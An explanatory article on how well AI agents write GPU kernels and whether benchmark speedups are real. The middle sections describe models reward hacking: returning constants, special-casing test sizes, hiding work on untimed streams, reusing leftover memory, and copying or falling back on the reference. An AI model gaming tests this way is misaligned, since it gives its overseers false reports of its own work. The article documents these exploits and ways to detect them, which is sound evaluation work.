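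Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained Seed 1.6 on a set of 6,000 synthetic tasks, excluding any whose code was more than 90% similar in structure to a KernelBench task. With up to 200 turns per task, the model's correct kernels averaged 0.69 times the speed of torch.compile before training and 2.11 times after it. In the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.46 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.42. A version of Seed 1.6 trained to write a kernel in one turn, without seeing test results, averaged only 0.69, so practice at using feedback seems to have been essential. The trained model did best on Level 2, where it averaged 2.80. Many of its training tasks were much like the ones in that level, which are short chains of standard PyTorch operations. On Level 3, which contains whole networks, it averaged 1.52.

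A specialised model can therefore beat a stronger general one at writing kernels, and its score is then weak evidence of its ability in the rest of AI research. None of these experiments tested whether training a model to write kernels also made it better at designing experiments or interpreting their results.

### What agents can do in 2026

METR's agents in early 2025 could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, mostly using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, a general coding tool. Their short prompt named an operation and asked the agent to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one, without looking at that kernel's code. The agent had to write its own tests and decide how to search. It worked on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, with one session for each input size.

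The agent's kernels were faster than those in human-maintained open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times. They were slightly slower on one of the other two, and ran at 0.77 times the library's speed on the other, the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, which is the latest version of that expert-written kernel. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it could tune each kernel to a single size, while a library has to support many.

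Chen and colleagues also tested whether a specialised scaffold still helps, using KDA-0.5, which adds profiling tools, a fixed workflow and advice on GPU programming. With Fable 5.1, it reached 0.95 times the performance of the plain prompt on single input sizes, but it still helped when one solution had to cover every size. So METR's large gain from scaffolding in 2025 may not carry over to newer models, which can do much of that work themselves. The evidence is inconclusive because part of KDA-0.5 is unpublished and Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct it. On nine input sizes, their version averaged 0.91 times the library's speed, while the kernels from KDA's original developers averaged 1.29 times.

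### Inventing a design and carrying it out

An agent can write a slow kernel because it never thought of a good design or because it coded a good design badly. *D2K-Bench* tries to tell these apart by running each agent twice on 26 tasks, once with an expert's design and once without. The agent doesn't have access to the expert's code in either run.

One task comes from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The plain PyTorch program updates a large rectangular matrix five times, and in one test case each matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. The expert's design has three levels:

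1. The algorithm: combine several updates in a smaller square matrix, and apply them to the large matrix only twice.
2. The flow of data: leave the large matrix unchanged while the small ones are updated.
3. Low-level tricks: some of the square matrices are symmetric, so calculate one half and copy it to the other.

Each agent had 350 turns per task, wrote in Triton and ran its code on B200 GPUs. The baseline for each task is the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote.

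| | Average speedup without the expert's design | Average speedup with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Expert's own code | 2.33 | 2.33 |

(Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 failed some tasks, which count as 0.5.)

These speedups look modest because they are measured against Fable 5's first kernels, which were already about 18 times as fast as PyTorch. Against PyTorch, the baseline that KernelBench uses, Astra's 2.68x speedup would be about 48x.

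Opus 4.8 reached about 59% of the expert code's speed without help and 99% with the expert's design, so it could implement designs that it had not found itself. Astra beat the expert code by 15% without the design and by 43% with it. Here too, the agents could specialise their kernels for the listed test cases, while each expert implementation had to cover all the cases in its task.

The expert's design includes low-level coding advice, so the split between invention and execution is blurred. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from that advice than from the instructions on data flow, while most of Astra's gain came from the algorithm. In a separate test, the agents wrote design proposals without code, and another language model graded them against the expert's design, giving credit for sound alternatives. Sol's proposals scored 72 out of 100 and Astra's 73, yet Astra's unaided kernels were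 twice as fast as Sol's. Either Sol is much worse than Astra at turning a plan into code, or the grader missed the details that make a kernel fast.

Other results from 2026 also suggest that the best models can invent designs. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents writing kernels for scientific computing, found that leading models stood out by reformulating the mathematics as well as tuning the code. On one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, Opus 5.5 had 24 hours to compress the intermediate results that a video generator stores for reuse. A human-designed method made this data 6.82 times smaller on average, and Opus 5.5's made it 19.86 times smaller, with better picture quality. The human method groups similar data and then rounds the remaining differences one number at a time. Opus 5.5's method found the main patterns in those differences, rounded the result, and gave the most common values the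 shortest codes. Hu and colleagues had already chosen the problem and the formula that scored compression against picture quality.

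## When is a reported speedup not real?

A reported speedup is real if the new kernel does the same work as the reference in less time, and the reference is a program someone would sensibly run. A benchmark can report a false speedup if a task needs almost no computing, a wrong answer passes the tests, the reference runs in a needlessly slow mode, or the grader times the wrong thing. Models often exploit such faults to get a high score instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

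### Tasks that need no computing

Some of the 45 tasks that METR removed from KernelBench had the same answer for every input. One applies softmax to a list of numbers and then takes the mean. The results of softmax always add up to 1, so the mean of a thousand of them is always 0.001. A kernel can output that number without doing the calculation.

METR looked for symptoms of such flaws and dropped tasks that showed them. It dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between -0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can swamp the result. KernelBench's tolerance is 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass these tasks. METR also dropped tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform or hardly changed with the random inputs. It rescued some tasks by varying the network's weights, but warned that some of the remaining tasks probably had flaws it had missed.

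A few tasks whose answer never changes can inflate an average speedup. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three Level 2 tasks whose correct answer is zero for every input. One shifts each group of numbers so that its average is zero, and then takes the average. GPT-5.5 recognised all three, returned zeros, and got speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. No correctness test can catch this, because zero is the right answer. If a model only matched the reference's speed on the other 97 Level 2 tasks, these three would raise its geometric mean speedup to 1.14x. Zhang and colleagues excluded the three tasks.

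For KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab preferred to repair tasks, and replaced them only when it found no fix:

- On Level 1, it corrected loss functions whose outputs had collapsed to nearly zero, and replaced two tasks.
- On Level 2, it reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax that came after a mean and could only produce ones.
- On Level 3, it changed the recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They now take this memory as an input and return it as an output, so that nothing leaks from one run into another.

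The lab also made many tasks bigger. The old ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100. When a task is that short, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The new version takes 6.97 milliseconds, within the lab's target range of 1 to 15 milliseconds.

It isn't always obvious which tasks are flawed. In the Level 1 task with the diagonal matrix, the reference multiplies that matrix by an ordinary one, including all the zeros off the diagonal. A kernel from Li and colleagues only scales each row of the ordinary matrix and runs 64 times as fast. The kernel is correct for every diagonal matrix, and anyone who had been running the reference would save that time. But the speedup is poor evidence of skill at writing kernels, since a programmer who noticed the zeros could get most of it in ordinary PyTorch. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA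 Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* treats this task as contaminated. Zhang and colleagues kept three Level 2 tasks that allow similar shortcuts, because their outputs still depend on the inputs.

### Wrong answers that pass the tests

KernelBench's ReLU task draws all its input values from between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a proper ReLU kernel for any other size. The program passed with a 374-fold speedup, the highest Zhang and colleagues saw on any task.

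More tests of the same kind would not have caught this, because they would all have used positive numbers. Tests at other sizes would have missed it too, since they would have triggered the proper kernel. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the sizes and changed the numbers. A kernel has to give the right output on four versions of the inputs:

1. The original inputs.
2. The inputs multiplied by 3, which can expose overflows and accumulated rounding errors.
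3. The inputs multiplied by 0.01, which can expose errors near zero, such as division by a tiny number.
4. The inputs multiplied by -1, which exposes kernels that assume positive numbers.

The negative inputs revealed the most failures. Zhang and colleagues did not change the input sizes because they consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one known size.

Some of the failures were honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This textbook shortcut loses precision when the two quantities are nearly equal. On the original inputs the kernel's error was below 0.0001, but on the tripled inputs it reached 0.236.

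The hidden tests also missed some hacks. After applying them, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers judged two of these to be legitimate uses of a fixed size and four to be hacks. One of the hacks calculated a loss by matching predictions with targets along the wrong axis of a grid. The loss was an average over about a billion random entries, so it came out almost the same either way.

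Another of the four is harder to call a hack. It calculates running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops once the product reaches zero. Any finite number times zero is zero, so the kernel gives a wrong result only if an infinity or an invalid value comes later in the row. But its speed depends on the test data, because products of numbers below 1 soon become too small for the computer to represent and are rounded to zero.

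The number of wrong kernels is probably higher than four. One of the two reviewing models flagged eight more on its own, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Even all twelve would be under 3% of the 453.

KernelBench v0.1 includes an optional tool for drawing test inputs from several distributions, including one with occasional extreme values. By default, the tasks still use a single distribution.

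### A reference running in slow mode

PyTorch normally stores each number in 32 bits. Since the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to 19 bits. This lets the GPU use its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices at once, and do the multiplication up to eight times faster. Neural networks usually lose very little accuracy. Users can turn TF32 on with one PyTorch setting, but KernelBench times its reference with it off.

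A reported speedup can come entirely from lower numerical precision. Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 8 milliseconds at full precision and 2 in TF32, a lower-precision format. If a model writes a program that turns on TF32 and calls cuBLAS, the library PyTorch itself uses, its speedup over the full-precision reference is 4. Against a reference that also uses TF32, the speedup is 1, because the model's code is no faster than PyTorch's own. Zhang and colleagues estimate that TF32 makes the reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks, mainly those that consist largely of matrix multiplication.

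This correction can also be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues' method replaces the reference's time without asking the models for new kernels. A kernel that uses cuBLAS to multiply at full precision is then compared with a reference that computes at lower precision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change penalises models for delegating work to cuBLAS.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in BF16, a 16-bit format common for large models. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so a generated kernel gains no advantage by turning them on. GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on Level 2, compared with 0.85 in the TF32 test. It solved 84.5% of the tasks in BF16 and 99% in TF32, so the two averages don't cover quite the same kernels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the average is higher because multiplication takes half as long in BF16, so the trips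 to memory that fusion saves make up more of the total time. GPT-5.5 could therefore produce real speedups on Level 2, but fusion could save a smaller share of the time in the TF32 test.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which several language models propose kernels and an evolutionary search builds on the fastest. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that the system could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. The technical paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported a median speedup of only 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch.

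Outsiders tested the kernels and couldn't reproduce the claimed speedups. A Twitter user, @main_horse, helped identify the reason, and by 24 February Sakana had admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues revised the paper and tightened the grader. They had used KernelBench's tasks without METR's filters and relied on their own checks of the top kernels.

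A few false results barely change the median, but they are likely to be among the largest speedups, which were the subject of Sakana's headline.

The suspiciously fast solution that METR threw out shows one way a program can pass without computing anything. The grader runs the reference, which leaves the correct output in GPU memory. When the new program allocates an empty array for its output, PyTorch may reuse the same block of memory without clearing it, so the array already contains the correct answer. A grader can prevent this by overwriting the memory between runs.

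Timing is another weak point. A GPU can work through several queues of jobs at once, called streams. If the grader times only the main stream, a program can move its work to another one and appear to finish early. Li and colleagues' system learned to do this during training and scored an 18-fold speedup without computing any faster. Streams also have legitimate uses, but METR threw out 17 solutions that used them because it had no way to time those solutions properly.

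A grader can wait for all streams to finish before it stops timing. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further and runs each kernel inside a working system that serves a language model. A separate process measures how long the model takes to produce its output. Work hidden on another stream either delays that output or makes it wrong.

Sakana's researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* in September 2025. Their new system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. When they excluded the nearly 90 of 200 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. One excluded task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel that replaced that step with the constant 1 ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

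Part of the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 came from removing real speedups. The researchers excluded many of the tasks because a language model had judged the reference inefficient, as with the diagonal matrix, where the gain is real but easy. Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the input sizes and starting weights and includes the backward pass. On its tasks, the system reached speedups of up to 2.5 in the forward pass and less in the backward pass.

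Reward hacking remained common in 2026. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran an optimising agent on 235 tasks taken from recent AI models and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. Their grader runs each kernel in an isolated process, fixes the GPU's clock speed and clears its cache. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has found that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, so it advises reading the code of any kernel with a high score.

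### How much GPT-5.5's score fell

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026 on an H200 GPU. Each model made five separate attempts at every task, without running its code or seeing errors, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Under KernelBench's usual rules, GPT-5.5's correct kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43. With the TF32 reference and the hidden tests, the figure was 0.88.

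| Model | Mean speedup of correct kernels | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Most of the fall came from the new TF32 baseline. On Level 2, switching to it lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90. Speedups multiply, so the two effects are best compared on a log scale, where the baseline accounts for about 95% of the fall on Level 2 and about 60% on Level 1. By a rough calculation from these figures, it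 accounts for at least three-quarters of the overall fall from 1.43 to 0.88.

The levels differ because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions. Many Level 1 tasks contain neither, and their simple operations are the easiest to fake. The hidden tests caught a faulty kernel from at least one of the seven models on 35 of the 250 tasks, 26 of them in Level 1. The TF32 reference cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 tasks. Neither happened on the other 162 tasks.

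GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 reference on 53% of the tasks, but large slowdowns on some of the others pulled its average speedup down to 0.88. Of its correct kernels, 28% also used more peak memory than PyTorch, which could rule them out on a GPU with little free memory.

The average is also sensitive to how strict the tests are. When Zhang and colleagues cut the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter test had rejected several slow kernels, which removed them from the average, but the kernels themselves hadn't improved.

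### Why agents can still score above 1

METR's agents reached an average speedup of 1.81 with models much older than GPT-5.5. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which is unrelated to METR's system of the same name, averaged 1.56 times the speed of default torch.compile on the 100 Level 1 tasks. These results are compatible with GPT-5.5's 0.88 because the tests differ in three ways.

Systems differ in how many attempts they get and what feedback they receive between attempts. GPT-5.5 had five attempts and no feedback, while METR's agents made as many as 300 and could build on their fastest kernels. PyTorch's system also measures how each kernel uses the GPU and revises the code accordingly.

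METR and the PyTorch team also used different baselines. METR compared its kernels with ordinary PyTorch code, while the PyTorch team used compiled code. Compiling doesn't automatically turn on TF32, so on tasks with a lot of matrix multiplication, a compiled baseline without TF32 could be easier to beat than an uncompiled one with it.

METR also treated failures and slowdowns more generously, counting both as a speedup of 1, while Zhang and colleagues left out failures and counted slowdowns in full. By METR's method, GPT-5.5's verified score would have to be above 1, because the model beat the reference on more than half of the tasks.

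Still, the agents' scores may be inflated. Zhang and colleagues expect that many published KernelBench results would change substantially under their rules. An agent that learns which hidden test it failed can also adjust its code to pass that test without fixing the underlying error.

### Checking a claim against the hardware

Some false speedups are physically impossible, and simple arithmetic can expose them. A kernel has to read its inputs from memory, do the necessary calculations and write its output. It can't finish sooner than the slower of these two limits:

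$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{peak calculation rate}}\right)$$

The ReLU task is a good example. Its input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 1.61 billion, at four bytes each. That makes 6.44 GB to read and another 6.44 GB to write. An H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the time is at least

$$\frac{12.88\ \text{GB}}{4{,}800\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 2.7\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

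ReLU needs so little arithmetic that the second limit doesn't matter. Suppose PyTorch uses only half of the available bandwidth and takes 5.4 milliseconds. The largest possible speedup is then 2. A speedup of 374 would mean finishing in 0.014 milliseconds, nearly 190 times faster than the memory allows, so a reader could reject the claim without seeing the code.

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a large matrix multiplication can run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds and the calculations take at least 0.14 milliseconds, so any reported time below 0.14 milliseconds is suspect. Real kernels rarely get very close to the limit, and the lab suggests investigating those that do.

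The speed limit has to be calculated from the work the task requires, which may be less than the work the reference does. In the diagonal-matrix task, the reference performs a huge number of multiplications by zero. Counting these could make Li and colleagues' legitimate kernel look impossibly fast. Small arrays cause a different problem because they can stay in the GPU's cache between runs, where the kernel reads them faster than main memory would allow. This is one reason to clear the cache before each timing.

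Passing the check doesn't show that a speedup is real, because a kernel can pass by giving wrong answers at a believable speed or by exploiting a slow reference. But very large speedups can also be real. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, describes kernelbench.com, an independent benchmark that measures kernels against the hardware's limits. Its creator audits every run for reward hacking before listing it, and has disqualified several impressive results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the audit with a kernel that ran a whole task in a single launch, 18.7 times as fast as the reference.

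Lin and colleagues score kernels against the hardware limit. A kernel gets 0.5 for matching a set baseline and 1 for reaching the limit, so the score shows how much room for improvement is left, which a speedup over PyTorch can't show.

### Is an exploit a sign of ability?

Some exploits require understanding. To write its ReLU program, GPT-5.5 had to recognize that the test inputs were all positive and that ReLU would therefore leave them unchanged. On the three tasks with an answer of zero, it had to follow a chain of operations and deduce that the terms cancelled. These skills are useful to an engineer, but they don't show that the model can write a fast kernel.

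Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU program deliberate reward hacking and argue that GPT-5.5 included the proper kernel to pass any test that used a different size. A more innocent reading is possible, because the prompt asked for fast code and showed the model how the test would generate its inputs. A careful programmer who specialised the code for those inputs would also add a general version for others. Engineers accept code that works only for one size but not code that works only for positive numbers, and the prompt may not have made that distinction clear. Either way, the program would be wrong in real use.

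Other exploits seem to come from a lack of ability. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent reward hacking when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. It copied the PyTorch reference into its answer, or wrapped its own code so that the reference would run if that code failed. They explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, cheating answers may be the only ones that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. They switched to a larger model partly for this reason.

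The larger model still avoided the hard part of some tasks. On Level 2 it fused easy operations such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes subtler evasions, such as a custom kernel that only copies PyTorch's finished result or adds zeros to it. The paper's remedy is a program that traces which code is used and a language model that reviews the answer.

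A search can also find an exploit that no model understood, such as a broken kernel that passes because the right answer happens to be left over in memory. We can learn about the grader from such an exploit, but almost nothing about the models.

An evaluator can learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. Zhang and colleagues did this for the four hacks their reviewers found. They removed the test inputs from the prompt, kept a general description of the data, and asked for new kernels. All four new kernels were correct, so the models had been able to do the task properly. Only the new kernels' running times can show whether they were also faster than PyTorch.

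## How much does a faster kernel speed up AI development?

A faster kernel shortens only the part of a job that the kernel handles. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours and one kernel accounts for 20 of them. If an engineer makes that kernel twice as fast, the 20 hours become 10 and the whole job takes 90, so training is 1.11 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the job would still take 80 hours, so training would be only 1.25 times as fast.

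### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. Call the original running time 1, and let the kernel take up a share f of it. If the kernel becomes s times faster, its part of the job takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole job:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

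With f = 0.2 and s = 2, the overall speedup is 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 here. Making this kernel ten times faster already gives 1.22, so speeding it up further adds little.

KernelBench measures s but gives no information about f. The formula also assumes that the parts of the job run one after another, but GPUs can often calculate while data from other GPUs is still arriving. In that case, a faster kernel may just leave the GPU waiting longer for the data.

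### How much of a real job can generated kernels reach?

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) set out to measure f by recording how long every kernel ran in seven workloads on A100 GPUs. The workloads came from two language models, the image classifier ResNet-50, and DLRM, a type of model that recommends content or ads.

They then sorted the kernels by how much they expected each could be improved. They counted FlashAttention and NVIDIA's library kernels for matrix multiplication and convolution as "already optimal". They called simpler operations, such as softmax, normalisation and table lookups, "addressable". Most of the remaining time went on copying and rearranging data.

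| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Speedup if addressable kernels took no time | Projected cut in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10 | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19 | 2.4% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20 | 2.5% |
| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72 | 6.2% |
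| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.86 | none given |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 2.24 | none given |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39 | 8.6% |

(Inference means running a trained model. The fourth column applies Amdahl's law to the third.)

The last column uses results from Agarwal and colleagues, who wrote 12 recommender tasks in KernelBench's format. Generated kernels beat the best PyTorch baseline on 5 of them, with a median speedup of 1.552x, which cuts a kernel's running time by 36%. A 36% cut on 5 of 12 tasks saves about 15% of the addressable time, and 15% of 58.2% is 8.6%.

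The projections are rough. Agarwal and colleagues applied the recommender results to the language models. Their KernelBench results were weaker, and using those would lower the language models' projected saving to between 0.6% and 1.2%. The 8.6% projected for the recommender also depends heavily on a single kernel, which looks up and adds table entries and takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. If an AI system can't improve that kernel, most of the projected saving disappears.

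The most doubtful assumption is that the library kernels, which experts have already tuned, can't get any faster. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a system that used reinforcement learning to write matrix multiplication kernels for A100 GPUs. These kernels ran 11.4% faster on average than the auto-tuned version of NVIDIA's library. In the 70-billion-parameter model, four matrix multiplication kernels take up 82.8% of the running time. If all four sped up by the same 11.4%, the running time would fall by 8.5%, over six times the saving projected from a large speedup of everything else.

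*FastKernels* tested kernels from five AI agents in 11 complete models on B200 GPUs. Tested in isolation, kernels from four of the agents averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times the speed of the production kernels, depending on the agent and type of task. Inside the models, no agent's average speedup exceeded 1.25 times, even after the researchers removed kernels that crashed or gave bad results. One image-recognition model ran 2.2 times as fast, but language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

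### Results from Google and Meta

Google has used AI-written code to train its own models. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that combines Gemini models with an evolutionary search.

One of AlphaEvolve's jobs was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The kernel uses tiling, and the best block size depends on the size of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the block size. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule without changing the kernel's mathematics, so its changes couldn't make the answers wrong. According to the technical paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, the researchers collected matrix sizes from real users of the kernel, gave half of them to the search, and tested whether the new rule also worked on the other half.

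The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of the training time. Making a kernel s times faster saves f(1 − 1/s) of the total, so

$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel took 23% less time, the share is 0.01/0.23, or about 4%. The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At a share of 5%, even a kernel that took no time would have cut training time by only 5%.

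AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% for a model that Google runs on GPUs. FlashAttention is one of the kernels that Agarwal and colleagues counted as already optimal. Human experts checked that the final code was correct for every possible input.

Meta has had much larger gains. *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel. The agent enabled one of Meta's advertising models to handle over 60% more requests than a version that already used torch.compile and chip makers' libraries, and it raised the training speed of another by over 25% on Meta's own chips. If these gains came from kernels alone, Amdahl's law implies that the replaced kernels had taken at least 37.5% of the first model's running time and 20% of the second's. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that recommendation models leave more room for improvement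 than language models.

The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Faster kernels alone could double the speed only if kernels had taken at least half of the training time. The model's quality also improved, which suggests that AlphaEvolve changed more than the kernels, since a faster kernel that does the same calculation doesn't make a model better.

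### What a kernel needs in production

A kernel in a working system has to handle whatever inputs arrive and work with the code around it. *FastKernels* put 110 sets of winning kernels into models without changing the kernels, and only 22 sets ran correctly. In most of the failures with a known cause, the new code was incompatible with tools such as torch.compile or crashed on input sizes that the kernel tests hadn't included. Some kernels passed every test but ruined the model's output, including one set that made an image generator produce only textures.

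Kernels that work on their own can also fail when combined. The agents wrote 71 whole-layer kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the production code. When the researchers also switched on the same agents' kernels for smaller operations, 26 of the 71 gave wrong results.

These failures can change which agent is best. On isolated kernels, Claude Code matched or beat the KDA scaffold when both used the same Claude model. But after the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, KDA's remaining kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only 6.

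*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists what else engineers need to put a generated kernel into use: tests based on real traffic, a quick way to go back to the old kernel, and a precise description of the input sizes, number formats and memory layouts the new kernel must support. The benchmark records the inputs that kernels receive while language models answer real users' prompts, and keeps about 50 test cases for each kernel.

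Numerical errors are a particular risk in training. *CuTeGen* (2026) reports that a competing system, CudaForge, switched to lower-precision numbers in 24% of its claimed speedups. Lower precision can be harmless in one run of a kernel, but training runs the same kernels repeatedly, and each update starts from weights that earlier rounding errors have changed. The damage may appear only after days of training.

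The kernel also has to fit in memory. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of KernelBench's single operations but on only 36% of its whole networks.

Large models also spend much of their time moving data between GPUs. *CommBench* cites a case in which communication took 43.6% of the forward pass during training of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few specialised parts of the network. If communication didn't overlap with other work, making all the other work instantaneous would speed up the forward pass by at most 2.3 times. With one attempt at each of the benchmark's communication tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code that ran at least 95% as fast as the expert version 30.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cheaper model, did so 45.5% of the time when given several rounds for about the same total cost.

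Finally, someone has to maintain the kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's paper on its system, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and can make that work obsolete. Meta has thousands of such kernels. A benchmark that tests each kernel once leaves out this repeated work, but AI agents could reduce it a lot. Meta says its agent does in hours what used to take experts weeks.

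### Cheaper computation and faster research

Small savings are worth a lot of money in frontier training. If a training run costs $500 million, a 1% saving is worth $5 million, far more than the search for a better kernel is likely to cost. The developer also saves money on later runs until it changes the model or the chips. Ten successive cuts of 1% reduce the running time by almost 10%. *KernelEvolve* makes the same argument about Meta's advertising systems, where small kernel improvements save millions of dollars.

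But a 1% cut ends a 90-day training run only about 22 hours early. The company can use the saved GPU time for more experiments, but researchers still have to choose and interpret them. This is why some forecasting models treat labour and computing power as separate inputs. If the researchers have already run their most promising experiments, they will probably learn less from the extra ones.

Amdahl's law applies to a research project too. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and the team spends four of them waiting for GPUs. Kernels that cut the waiting time by 10% would save 0.4 weeks and make the project 1.04 times as fast. Even with no waiting, the project would still take six weeks.

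An agent could speed up a project more by writing kernels quickly than by making them run faster. Suppose a researcher spends three of the project's other six weeks writing kernels, perhaps to compare a new form of attention fairly with the old one. If an agent does that work in a day, the project takes a little over seven weeks and goes about 1.4 times as fast, even if the agent's kernels are no better than a person's. KernelBench doesn't measure the time saved in writing kernels, because its speedups compare only how long finished kernels take to run.

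A new kernel can also make more chips usable. *KernelEvolve* explains that one missing kernel can keep a model from running wholly on a new type of chip. Engineers then have to run part of the work on separate processors or delay the launch. When Meta moved the data preparation for one model to separate machines, the time within which 99% of requests finished rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Writing the missing kernel removes the need for separate machines, and its value has little to do with how much faster it runs than PyTorch.

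Google's experience suggests the labour savings are real. The *AlphaEvolve* paper says the work on Gemini's kernel took days instead of several months of engineering, although the announcement says it replaced only weeks of expert effort. Google DeepMind says this lets researchers "innovate faster", but doesn't report how much sooner any research project finished.

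## What do broader research benchmarks test that kernel tasks leave out?

In a KernelBench task, the model is given a finished program and has to write a faster one. Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run, notice when a promising result is a fluke, and give up on ideas that aren't working. Several benchmarks released since late 2024 leave more of these decisions to the agent, although most still need a goal that can be expressed as a number.

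### RE-Bench

METR released *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on the same research-engineering problems under the same time limits. It has seven environments, each with a starting solution, access to GPUs and a program that scores the result.

| Environment | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
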